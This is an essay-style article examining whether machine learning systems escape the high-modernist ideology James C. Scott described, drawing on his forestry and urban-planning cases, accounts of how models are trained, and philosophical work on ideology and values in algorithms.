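# Whether machine learning systems are free of high-modernist ideology

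## What is high-modernist ideology?

High-modernist ideology is the belief that scientific knowledge entitles experts to completely redesign society, nature and people's habits. The term comes from James C. Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) tries to explain why so many well-meant schemes of the twentieth century ended badly. His worst cases are the collectivisation of farming in Russia, the Great Leap Forward in China and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. He also includes less dramatic failures, such as new cities that never suited the people living in them. He thinks these failures were partly due to the planners' beliefs and the kind of visual order they liked.

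Governments and companies now use machine learning systems for some of the planner's work, such as sorting applicants or forecasting demand. Engineers fit the behaviour of these programs to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. Asking whether the systems are free of the planners' ideology requires a fairly exact account of that ideology and some idea of how people make the systems.

### The belief and its holders

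Scott traces high modernism to the ordinary faith in progress that came with industrialisation in Western Europe and North America, from about 1830 to the First World War. That faith had good grounds, since a sixty-year-old in Manchester at the end of the nineteenth century had seen steam power and the factory remake the textile trade within a single lifetime. High modernism was the "muscle-bound" version of this faith. Its holders expected knowledge and production to keep growing in a straight line, and they expected to master nature, including human nature. They thought experts could design a social order that fit the natural laws science had uncovered. Scott's list of what they sought to redesign includes even diet, housing, child rearing and posture.

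High modernists came from every part of the political spectrum. Scott's examples include Lenin, the Shah of Iran, the New York planner Robert Moses and Julius Nyerere, the Tanzanian leader who moved his country's farmers into planned villages.

Scott distinguishes high modernism from science as scientists practise it. High modernism was a faith that borrowed the authority of science and technology, and its holders were unscientifically optimistic about what planning could do. He gives the example of agricultural specialists in the colonies and poor countries who scorned local farmers' methods without testing them. To be scientific, the specialists would have had to ask why the farmers used those methods. Instead, they assumed that the farmers were backward.

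High-modernist ideology also served the interests of those who held it. Huge dams, centralised transport hubs and grid cities suited both the vision and the political interests of the officials who ordered them, a match that Scott calls an "elective affinity". Engineers, planners and technicians gained status because the ideology made them the designers of the new order. Agricultural specialists had a professional reason to look down on practical knowledge, since the more a cultivator knows, the less anyone needs a specialist. Scott thinks the planners sincerely wanted to improve the human condition. But because their beliefs and interests favoured the same projects, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and critics of his causal account doubt that belief mattered as much as he supposes.

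### Four elements of a disaster

Ideology alone wrecks nothing in Scott's account. He names four elements, and holds that a full-fledged disaster needs all of them.

The first is the administrative simplification of nature and society. A state cannot tax, conscript or vaccinate people it knows nothing about, so its officials draw up censuses, maps and registers that keep the few facts they need and drop the rest. The result is legibility, a simplified record of people and things that lets a state or a firm act on them from a distance. Such records can also change what they describe. Once courts and police enforce a land register's categories, the register determines who holds the land. Scott regards these simplifications as unremarkable tools, as necessary for social welfare as for despotism.

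High-modernist ideology is the second element and supplies what Scott calls "the desire" to use the tools for remaking society. The third is an authoritarian state with the will and coercive power to act on that desire. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, typically after a war, revolution or economic collapse, and sometimes under late colonial rule.

In a later chapter of the book, Scott restates the scheme with three elements and includes the aspiration to order nature and society in high modernism itself. The distinction between the tool and the wish to use it is therefore less firm than it appears in the list of four.

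Scott thinks high-modernist ideas could spur useful reform where planners had to bargain with organised citizens, as in parliamentary countries, and he does not consider utopian aims dangerous in themselves. He names three barriers that restrained these ideas: a private sphere that the state may not enter, an economy too complex for officials to run in detail and, by far the most important, working representative institutions. He compares the last to the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a free press and elections prevent famines, because rulers who must face voters have a reason to act in time. He also credits high-modernist simplification with contributing to public health programmes, universal schooling and equality before the law, and notes that the doctors and engineers who pushed for them often had to fight prejudice and vested interests.

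*High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on Scott's book, reads him as anti-authoritarian, not as an enemy of science or modern life. That seems right, though it leaves his argument open to use by readers with a more definite economic programme. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) placed the book at the end of the long campaign by the Austrian school of free-market economists against central planning. Scott had tried to prevent that reading. He wrote that large-scale capitalism makes the world uniform just as powerfully as the state does, except that for capitalists simplification must be profitable. His argument therefore applies to companies as well as ministries, and the social scientists Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade have since coined "high-tech modernism" for the use of machine learning to classify people and allocate things.

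### Six marks of the ideology

Six features of high modernism recur in Scott's general chapter on the subject and in his study of the architect Le Corbusier. Scott doesn't present them as a checklist, but they are specific enough to look for in a machine learning system.

1. **Confidence that science can design social order.** In 1782 the French philosopher Condorcet predicted that the sciences of man would advance as surely as physics. By the middle of the next century officials had statistics on births, crime and suicide, and society had come to look like an object that one could describe scientifically. From describing it to redesigning it was, Scott thinks, a small step.
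2. **A break with inherited practice.** Any custom without a scientific justification, from the structure of the family to the way people farm, is a candidate for replacement. The most radical planners wanted to wipe the slate clean and begin from zero.
3. **Dismissal of other sources of judgement, politics included.** If a social problem has one correct solution, only those with the knowledge to find it are fit to decide, and bargaining can only spoil the answer. People who object need educating, or else pushing aside.
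4. **Present costs accepted for a future held to be certain.** People normally discount a benefit that may never arrive. A gain worth 100 with an even chance of coming about justifies a cost of up to 50. Anyone who believes the gain certain will pay nearly 100 for it. Scott sees this reasoning in the five-year plans of socialist states.
5. **Order judged by how it looks from above.** High modernists tended to assume that an efficient city, village or farm would look regimented and geometrical, and they took the look as evidence of the efficiency.
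6. **Few, sharply specified goals, preferably quantified.** To plan for a large population from above, the planner must state exactly which values to maximise and must keep their number small, "preferably to a single value".

High modernism's trust in science, contempt for custom and impatience with politics are beliefs, which a person can state and defend. Its preference for geometry is a taste. Working towards a single number is a way of setting up a problem, and an official can do that without holding any ideology, as the foresters of eighteenth-century Germany did.

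### The forest

Scientific forestry developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800, before high modernism proper. Scott tells its history as a parable. It is only a slight exaggeration to say that the crown's interest in its forests was limited to the revenue it could extract from timber each year. Villagers also grazed animals in the forest, fed them on leaves, gathered fruit and firewood, and made medicines from bark and roots, but the revenue figure left out most of these uses.

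To get the figure, foresters had to count trees. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side across a carefully surveyed sample plot, marking every tree with a nail whose colour showed which of five sizes it was. Each man started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could subtract those left over to find how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters could then estimate the whole forest's timber and, at given prices, its revenue. Mathematicians later worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained and compiled tables by size and age, which let a forester assess an entire forest from a desk.

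At first the foresters only kept records, but then they changed the forest to fit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Unskilled crews could manage such a forest by following a few written rules. Foresters also came to like the look of neat rows and to treat them as a sign of good management, and inspectors reviewed a forest much as an officer reviews troops.

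The method worked well for one generation of trees, which might be eighty years. Yields and profits rose, and foresters across the world copied the Germans. Problems appeared with the second planting of conifers. The first crop of Norway spruce had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up over a very long time, and clearing dead wood and undergrowth had removed much of what renewed that soil. One German forester estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms flattened stands in which every tree was the same age. The foresters put up nesting boxes for the missing birds and introduced ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended, but they kept planting a single species.

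The foresters in this episode served a treasury and were not trying to build a new society. Yet they had a narrow goal and, a little later, a fondness for straight lines, which together were enough to do slow and expensive damage. In Scott's own parable, then, two of the marks appear without the ideology.

### The city

Le Corbusier combined all six. Born Charles-Edouard Jeanneret in Switzerland, he was an architect active between about 1920 and 1960, and his doctrines influenced city planning far beyond the few things he built. His Plan Voisin would have replaced the centre of Paris. For Rio de Janeiro he designed an elevated motorway six kilometres long and a hundred metres up, combined with a continuous line of fifteen-storey flats. He drew these cities as seen from an aeroplane or from far out at sea, with no reference to their history. When the Soviet authorities found his plan for Moscow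 too radical, he removed the references to Moscow and offered nearly the same design for Paris.

Le Corbusier insisted that streets meet at right angles. When critics said that real streets meet at all sorts of angles, he replied that this variety was exactly what he was getting rid of. He claimed that machines, science and nature justified his preference, but Scott shows that none of them does. Locomotives, cars and aeroplanes have curves. If simplicity were the test, a circle would do as well as a square. A straight avenue across hilly ground is also very expensive to build. The preference was a matter of taste, and it is an unusually clear example of someone borrowing scientific authority for a taste.

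Le Corbusier also wanted each district to have only one function. This does make planning easier. If a road exists only to carry cars between two points, a planner can rank two designs by speed and cost, and every further purpose makes the comparison harder. The approach works less well for homes. He estimated that a person needed fourteen square metres, or ten if residents cooked and did their laundry communally, but people use a home for work, privacy, gossip and seeing friends, which have no obvious unit of measurement.

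"The despot is not a man. It is the Plan," Le Corbusier wrote, and he boasted that its makers had drawn it up away from the cries of the electorate and without regard to existing regulations or the constitution. He dedicated his main book, *The Radiant City*, to authority. He was sure that residents would eventually welcome the result. The architects' congress that promoted his doctrines proposed in its manifesto that primary schools teach the principles of scientific housing, so that pupils would grow up to be the right sort of client.

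Scott admits that Le Corbusier's views were extreme, and picks him because he followed the logic of high modernism further than others dared. Hardly any government built what he drew, so his plans illustrate high-modernist thinking but provide little evidence of its results. Brasília, the capital that Brazil began building in the late 1950s, provides better evidence. Its designers, Lucio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer, applied Le Corbusier's doctrines to an empty site. They left out the street corners, small squares and pavement cafés where people in older Brazilian cities ran into one another, and built a central plaza so vast that Scott compares meeting a friend there to meeting in the Gobi desert.

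### What the plans left out

Scott uses two Greek words for knowledge to explain why such schemes failed. Techne is knowledge that can be stated as explicit general rules and that holds everywhere, for example that ten times ten is a hundred. Metis is practical knowledge that comes from long experience of a particular place or task and is hard to write down as rules. A ship's captain understands navigation in general, but on nearing a large port hands the ship over to a local pilot, who knows the currents and sandbars of that harbour and might be of little use in another.

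Metis can be accurate without being theoretical. Native Americans are said to have advised European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves reached the size of a squirrel's ear, so the planting date varied with each valley and each year's weather. Scott compares this rule with a formula by the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who calculated when the lilacs would bloom in Brussels from the sum of the squared daily temperatures since the last frost. The formula was probably quite accurate, but no gardener would use it. Scott accepts that a botanist could restate the rule about oak leaves in scientific terms, but he objects to experts who recognise only knowledge that comes in their own form.

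Scott argues that formal plans always depend on metis, practical know-how that the planners have not recorded. Trade unionists exploit this in work-to-rule strikes, in which employees follow every regulation to the letter and production slows drastically. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American heavy-equipment maker, workers returned to the engineers' procedures, knowing these were slower than the methods they had devised themselves. A planner who suppresses such know-how harms the plan as well as the people. Scott also concedes that local knowledge is often tied to domination and monopoly, and that farmers who experiment without proper controls can draw false conclusions.

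### How people make a machine learning system

A modern machine learning system is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its developers collect and clean data, and they choose an objective, the quantity that training should raise or lower. For a program that labels photographs, the objective might measure how far its labels are from the correct ones. In each round of training, the program produces outputs for some examples, a formula scores the outputs, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the weights encode whatever patterns in the data helped improve the score. Engineers don't write out these patterns, and researchers still understand them poorly.

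Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy. For example, developers who want a video site to satisfy its viewers may train its recommendation program to increase the minutes viewers spend watching.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through this process in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that followed. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right word, and about 4.6 if it gave that word a one in a hundred chance. For a leading model, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not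 yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Further training makes it do so. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also ask people which of two answers is better, and use these judgments to train a second program, the reward model, which scores answers. They fit the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Then they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, they can reward correct answers directly, without human judges.

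Some developers also train their models on published principles for how a model should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present *Claude's Constitution* as a description of Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models, and they list several of those models among its authors. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training, to generate artificial training data and to rank the model's responses. Azar adds that the new version relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping make biological weapons.

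OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models now take more consequential actions and need to use judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining under human oversight.

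## Why might machine learning systems be thought free of it?

Nobody seems to have defended the whole claim that machine learning systems are free of high-modernist ideology, so any case for it is a reconstruction. Critics have traced high modernism to the planners' tastes and careers, their contempt for what ordinary people knew, and their refusal to learn from failure. A machine learning system appears to have none of these. Some researchers would add that it is only a tool and so cannot have an ideology.

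### No taste and no stake

In his Slate Star Codex review of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott Alexander calls high modernism "an aesthetic taste masquerading as a scientific philosophy". By his account, most high modernists knew little of the relevant mathematics or science, and played at being rational by arranging things in evenly spaced grids. They also had careers to advance, and foresters and town planners won promotion even though the trees sickened and people fled the new housing blocks.

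A program that allocates school places or forecasts demand for electricity seems to have neither the planner's vanity nor the planner's love of visible order. It has no career, and it gets no pleasure from a tidy map. If it performs badly, its owners can retrain it or switch it off without a fight over anyone's reputation. Alexander doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly naturally from his reading that removing the planner would remove both motives. Language models are a less clear case because they learn from text by people who had such tastes, so whether they have picked up a liking for visible order needs to be tested.

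The best reply comes from Alexander himself, who describes the high modernists as "pawns in service of a deeper motive", the state's wish to make people and property legible. A scheme could fail the people living under it and still succeed for the state, because it made them easier to tax and supervise. Alexander is more cynical here than Scott, who thought the planners sincerely wanted to improve people's lives.

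Some of the cases that Alexander takes from Scott's book don't involve taste. France in the eighteenth century taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count without going inside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and the damage to their health lasted for more than a century. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered Filipinos to take permanent Hispanic surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages of it, so in some towns everyone's surname began with the same letter. Priests and officials had to refuse any document that used another name. The governor wanted a complete list of subjects and taxpayers. An official with that aim would find a machine learning system very useful, even if it had no bias toward grids.

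Having no stake is probably not an advantage either. Scott called metis "partisan knowledge" because its holder usually cares a great deal about one particular outcome. *James C Scott Seeing Like a State*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats his example of marine insurance, in which an insurer can work from the average accident rate but a sailor wants to know whether this voyage will be safe. A system trained to reduce its average error is in the insurer's position. Planners also liked to claim detachment. Le Corbusier boasted that "serene and lucid minds" had drawn up his plan, but it is easier for planners to be serene when they will not have to live in what they design.

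### Learning from what exists

For decades, programmers tried to make machines intelligent by turning experts' knowledge into explicit rules. Lowney recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026) that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never drive cars, because nobody could lay out a driver's skills as the instructions a computer needs. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi said of such skills that we can know more than we can tell. Cars now drive themselves in American cities, largely because engineers let programs learn from examples instead of trying to write every instruction. Lowney treats AI's recent progress in *AI and Body Knowing* (2026) as strong support for Polanyi's view of how people know things.

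If high modernism tried to govern by techne alone, then a program without written rules looks like a different sort of instrument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) looks back over seventy years of AI research and finds that general methods with a great deal of computing power kept beating methods that built in what researchers knew about a subject. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

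Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry. Because the world is endlessly complex, he argues, they should build in only methods that let a machine find that complexity for itself. The experts in his story behave much like Scott's, though he isn't writing about politics. They have a tidy theory that they find satisfying to apply, but their subject turns out not to fit it.

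Sutton's account partly undercuts this argument, however. In it, people with long experience of a particular craft lose out to a general method that works in much the same way for chess and for speech, much as a farmer might be displaced by an agronomist. A program that learns Go purely by playing against itself takes nothing from human players. It breaks with inherited practice more completely than Le Corbusier did, though the rules of Go are fixed and nobody has to live in the result, as people do in a planned city. The argument from learning therefore works best for systems that engineers fit to records of what people have done or written.

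Language models are the obvious example. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, Henry Farrell says that they represent and simplify the text they were trained on, but are not rules or anything like rules. He writes that they are "not techne, even if they are not metis either". He considers it an open question whether they can capture some of the tacit knowledge that Scott valued, and whether they will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

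Farrell's verdict seems right on both counts. A language model can respond sensibly to an odd case without consulting a rule, as an experienced person can. But metis comes from practice, and a language model is trained mostly on the written record of other people's practice, which will be least complete where local know-how matters most. A model trained on every farming manual in print may still lack what a family has learned from farming a particular slope.

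Even so, reading what people write is an improvement on having them tick boxes. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) takes up Scott's idea of legibility and proposes using language models to extend it to human meaning and context. An official with ten thousand letters of complaint could learn what people objected to without making them choose from a list of eight grievances. This would remove one old excuse for crude categories. It would also let the official learn more about people's lives, and the villagers Scott describes generally did not welcome that kind of scrutiny.

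The standard reply to the argument from learning is that a system that learns from the past tends to preserve it. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson traces the problem to David Hume. Any finite body of data is compatible with many conclusions, so a learner has to assume something the data do not contain. The most basic assumption is that the future will be like the past. In a place with a history of injustice, this assumption alone is enough to produce unjust predictions. For example, a program fitted to a firm's past hiring decisions will tend to favour the sort of person the firm used to hire.

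This bias is nearly the opposite of high modernism, whose adherents wanted to discard existing customs and start over. Anyone who makes this reply therefore concedes a good part of the argument. A learned model may well be free of high modernism's contempt for custom and still perpetuate bad customs.

But "the past" here means the recorded past, and much of that record consists of forms, registers and categories that earlier officials and planners drew up for their own purposes. A model fitted to a land register learns who appears in the register. If the register omits customary users of the land, more training on it won't recover them.

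The conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott offers a less obvious objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) explains that he regarded ideologies as abridgements of practical experience for people who have none of their own. He thought they could be useful to newcomers to politics but became dangerous when they came from some other activity, such as war or industry. If ideologies arise this way, a system that draws on experience could still have one, because it could condense the habits of one trade and apply them to another.

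The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati worries about the shift away from explicit knowledge. In his column "Polanyi's Revenge" in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that learning from examples was the right approach to recognising faces, since people can't say how they do it. He objects to using it where people already have good rules. He says he has heard of companies that turn their own standard procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures back. The more serious problem is for people who want to challenge a decision. A tenant can argue with a written rule or ask an official for reasons, but can do neither with a few billion weights, and Kambhampati thinks this makes machine decisions much harder to contest. So even a system free of the high-modernist belief that objectors have nothing to contribute can leave them with just as little to say.

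### Correction by error

Scott's planners were bad at noticing failure. Alexander describes African governments that resettled people in villages where the crops failed. When the people left, the governments brought them back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a sense of "ideology" that involves the same stubbornness, a closed worldview that protects its holder from new or contrary experience.

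Training seems to guard against overconfidence because it consists of reducing a measured error, and an engineer's certainty that the system will work does not change the measurement. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) make a related point when they describe algorithms as combining the logic of bureaucracy with that of markets, since algorithms create and apply categories but also adjust themselves. A reader commenting on *James C Scott Seeing Like a State* suggests that successful large schemes usually spread things that had already worked, with variations, while the failures spread things that planners expected to work. Training is closer to the successful pattern. Nobody in this debate puts the argument in quite these terms, but it is perhaps the strongest of the four because overconfidence did the most to turn the bad plans Scott describes into disasters.

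However, a machine learning system corrects only the errors that its objective counts. If the German foresters had trained one to predict timber revenue, its predictions would have steadily improved, but the villagers' loss of firewood and medicinal bark would never have counted as an error, however severe it was.

The data don't determine how much each kind of mistake matters, either. In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg repeats Johnson's example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. People would tolerate more mistakes from it if it switched on the office lights than if it stopped a car from hitting someone. Let *p* be the program's estimate of the chance that a shape is a person, and suppose that failing to brake for a person is a thousand times as bad as braking for a shadow. Braking is then the better choice whenever 1,000 × *p* is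 greater than 1 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1 in 1,001, about 0.1 percent. For the office light, where either mistake is a minor nuisance, the threshold might be a half. The program and its data could be identical in both cases, so someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

A system with low error can also be right for a bad reason. Kambhampati mentions that surgical ink next to a harmless mole could easily mislead a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma. Presumably doctors had tended to mark the suspicious moles in the program's training pictures, so the ink was a good clue there and training rewarded the program for using it.

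Another difficulty is that a system's outputs can change the world that later supplies its data. In a discussion of ideology reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss considers self-fulfilling beliefs. If people think that the members of some group are lazy and unreliable, and treat them accordingly, the members may become so. Geuss sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief as long as one knows it is self-fulfilling. He considers it ideological to cite the belief to justify the treatment, as though the evidence were independent of that treatment.

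Scott's planners had to ignore contrary evidence, but a machine learning system could be used in a way that prevents such evidence from being collected. Suppose a bank's program predicts that businesses in one district will fail, and the bank stops lending there. More of them then fail for lack of credit, so the prediction seems confirmed when the program is next trained. The bank has no record of which businesses it turned away would have repaid their loans, so the program's mistakes about them aren't counted, and its measured error keeps falling.

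Finally, correction usually depends on people. In many systems the weights stay fixed after training, and they improve only if somebody collects the results, compares them with what should have happened and pays for more training. Few software contracts last long enough for anyone to notice losses like the foresters', which took a whole generation of trees to appear.

### A tool without beliefs

The last and simplest argument is that an ideology consists of beliefs and a machine learning system has none, so it has no ideology. Researchers who measure the political leanings of language models often make similar points. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) warns that models do not follow an agenda or fit their opinions into a coherent picture of the world as people do. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) prefers to say that ideology is "manifested in" models rather than that models "have"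 it. The public is split on the related question of bias. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, which Johnson cites, 40 percent of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, and 58 percent thought that programs would always reflect it.

People have long called things ideological that have no beliefs, so a system's lack of beliefs does not by itself show that it is free of ideology. *The Radiant City* is a high-modernist book, although books believe nothing. A census form that lists only one kind of household conveys a view of the family. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "ideology" means, and the word is notoriously hard to define. Three senses matter here, and all appear in the work that Eagleton reprints, although Geuss arranges them differently.

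An ideology may be a set of beliefs. Geuss discusses a demanding version of this idea, the sociologist Daniel Bell's "total ideology", which has four parts: a programme of action, an explicit theory of how society works on which the programme is based, the aim of transforming society as a whole, and more confidence than the evidence warrants. High modernism fits this definition almost perfectly. A system that forecasts demand for electricity has none of the four parts. A language model can write such a programme on request, but it can write the opposite just as quickly, and writing a manifesto is very different from believing it. In this sense of ideology, the argument that machine learning systems are free of high modernism is sound for most of them. For language models, the answer depends largely on whether they have beliefs at all, which philosophers dispute.

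An ideology may also be a disposition, a settled tendency to act and judge in a certain way. Geuss's broadest sense of the word includes attitudes, gestures and rituals as well as beliefs. In his example, peasants in the Abruzzi in 1600 and English Catholics in Toronto in 1950 both practised baptism, but they can hardly have had the same ideas about it. Baptism was part of both groups' ideology, and one could describe the practice without knowing what anyone thought about it.

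Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses when people question it repeatedly on political matters. They point out that political scientists already treat legislators this way, inferring ideology from votes without looking inside anyone's mind. They also note that models, unlike people, are not pushed toward consistency by discomfort at contradiction or by group membership, and that a model's answers vary a good deal with the role and wording the user gives it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats ideology in these systems as a product of context, not a fixed attribute.

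A model could therefore have a high-modernist disposition without believing anything. For example, it might tend to recommend clearing a site when the facts favour repairing what is there. This tendency would count as a disposition only if it persisted when the model's role and the phrasing of the request changed, so a single grand plan, produced when a user asked for one, would be very weak evidence.

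In the third sense, an ideology is a set of ideas that helps keep an arrangement of power in place. Geuss takes this sense from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and he distinguishes ideas that stabilise an arrangement from ideas that justify it. The belief that a ruling class is ruthless and unbeatable will keep people quiet, but it does not make the rulers look right. Suppose a housing authority refuses two tenants because of a computer's score. One thinks that nobody ever wins against the computer and gives up, while the other thinks that the score is neutral arithmetic and concludes that there is nothing to object to.

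The tenants hold both ideas, not the machine, so the argument about tools is irrelevant here. A system can play a part in an ideology as the subject of people's beliefs. Even the claim that a tool has no ideology can become one of those beliefs, if officials use it to dismiss complaints.

Geuss observes that showing that an idea supports unequal power does not condemn it unless the power is unjustified or greater than society needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone who says an idea exists *because* it serves the powerful must supply a mechanism that keeps such ideas going and lets others die out. For the scores, one would have to show, for example, that housing authorities choose systems because those systems reduce the number of appeals.

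If every leaning counts as ideology, no system is free of it and the question isn't worth asking. In *The Insidious Ambiguity of Ideology*, Molly Brigid McGrath objects to the everyday notion that all thinking is ideological. She blames this notion on people confusing several specialised meanings of the word, and would reserve the term for a particular vice in how people think. High modernism is more specific still, so a leaning towards lower taxes or longer prison sentences doesn't by itself make a system high-modernist.

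Johnson separates three versions of the claim that algorithms are free of values. The first is that human values play no part at all, which she thinks is obviously false because the data already contain social patterns. The second is that engineers make neutral choices with the data they get. The third is that they could in principle do so if they set aside profit and every other worldly pressure. Johnson denies even this. Engineers have to choose between, say, a simple model and a flexible one, and she argues that a preference for simplicity is not always neutral. Researchers on the sleeping drug Ambien, for example, made the simplifying assumption that a man's metabolism could stand for everybody's, much as the foresters' standard tree stood for the forest. American regulators approved the drug in 1992 at one dose for everyone. About twenty years later, it emerged that many women had been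 taking nearly twice what they should, and some were still impaired when they drove the next morning.

Sterkenburg thinks some of Johnson's reasoning is too quick. Machine learning textbooks give real reasons for preferring one method to another that concern getting the right answer. Yet he agrees that putting a method into practice always brings in other values, which he places in the engineers' choices rather than in the algorithm. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the ideal of value-free machine learning "dead and buried" and asks which values are legitimate in the field.

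It seems settled that machine learning systems reflect values, but values alone don't make an ideology. An engineer might value modesty about what can be learned from a model, a right of appeal for everyone it affects, and respect for local practice. Finding high modernism requires knowing its particular marks and where to look for them.

### Four places to look

Suppose a housing authority uses a machine learning system to rank districts for redevelopment. The system ranks an old quarter of workshops, small shops and crowded flats first, and the authority prepares to demolish it. The outcome looks like something Le Corbusier might have ordered. If an ideology was responsible, it could lie in the system's objective, in what the system learned, in the people who built it or in the authority.

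The objective is the easiest to inspect. If it rewards only new floor space per pound spent, it shows the high-modernist habit of planning for a few sharply specified goals, whatever anyone involved may believe. Evidence would include the formula, records of what its designers considered and dropped, and the result of changing it. If adding the workshop jobs to the formula moves the old quarter to the bottom of the ranking, the original objective was responsible for its higher place. But a narrow objective is weak evidence of ideology by itself, because people also choose narrow objectives to save time or because better data don't exist. The evidence would be stronger if records showed that the designers thought the things they left out were unimportant, not merely hard to measure.

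Learned dispositions matter most in language models that give advice. To test for them, a researcher has to question the model many times, keeping the facts constant and varying everything else. For example, Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models 1,221 bills from Congress, a large set of Supreme Court cases and 46 survey questions, to place the models on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters. They then repeated the tests with different wording and with no assigned role, and shuffled the order of the answers. A comparable test for high modernism might describe the same quarter as a neat grid and as a tangle of alleys, with identical figures for rents, fires and disease. If the model recommended demolishing the tangle more often, across many wordings and roles, that would be evidence of a preference for order. The evidence would be stronger if its answers cited efficiency, since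 the figures gave no grounds for that reason.

The builders of these systems are human, so they can clearly hold beliefs. Farrell sees a resemblance between the old planners and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who were convinced that algorithms and objective functions would make the world more efficient and harmonious. He cites a memo in which the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote, "We connect people. Period". Rob Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, finds high modernism in the belief that engineers can program a general decision-making machine that will do better than the people directly involved in a situation.

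Even distrust of built-in theories can become a theory. Oakeshott complained that the economist Friedrich Hayek, in attacking central planning, had produced "a plan to resist all planning", and Kambhampati suspects something similar of researchers who refuse on principle to tell a system anything they know. But speeches and memos are poor evidence of what people believe, particularly when the speaker is selling something. Scott had the same difficulty with his engineers, who believed in the dams they also stood to gain from. Cases where belief and profit conflict are more informative. A company would look like a believer if it continued a failing scheme at its own expense because it was certain the scheme was right, and more like a business if it dropped the scheme as soon as customers complained.

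The institution that uses the system may be the most important place to look for ideology, and the evidence there is more ordinary. The French Marxist Louis Althusser located ideology in practices and institutions, and even a non-Marxist can see why an inquiry into a housing authority should start with its procedures. These include whether local officials can overrule the ranking, whether they ever do, and whether residents learn of the decision in time to fight it. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) argues that machine learning attracts governments because it combines legibility with scale, and that the people subject to such systems often cannot opt out. In one case it describes, people who wanted to opt out had to hand over more information by sending in a picture of their government identification.

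Comparing institutions that use the same system would help to separate their influence from the system's. Two authorities might buy the same program, with the same weights and objective, and get the same ranking of districts. If one used the ranking to decide which districts to visit and the other used it to decide which to demolish, the difference could not have come from the program.

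## What outlook comes with the developers' choice of objective?

Organisations that commission a machine learning system usually start with a broad goal, such as helping the sickest patients, taxing people fairly or laying out a pleasant district. Somebody then has to turn that goal into a quantity that a computer can raise or lower. Most decisions about what matters happen at this stage, usually before training begins.

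### From an aim to a number

Data scientists call this work "problem formulation". A good example is the program that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such programs assessed roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

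The hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, because it depends on how the same person would fare both with the care and without it. The hospitals therefore assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most, which turned a question about cause and effect into one about predicting need.

The developers then needed a label, a recorded quantity that stands for the target in the training data. Health has many dimensions and no single precise measure, but insurance claims record what each patient's care cost. The developers therefore trained the program to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year.

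Developers also have to set weights, which determine how much each goal or mistake counts. Suppose a program is correct for 95 percent of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 60 percent of the rest. If every patient counts equally, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5 percent. If the two groups count equally, it is 77.5 percent. Both figures are correct, but a developer who sees only the first may not notice that the program is much less accurate for the smaller group.

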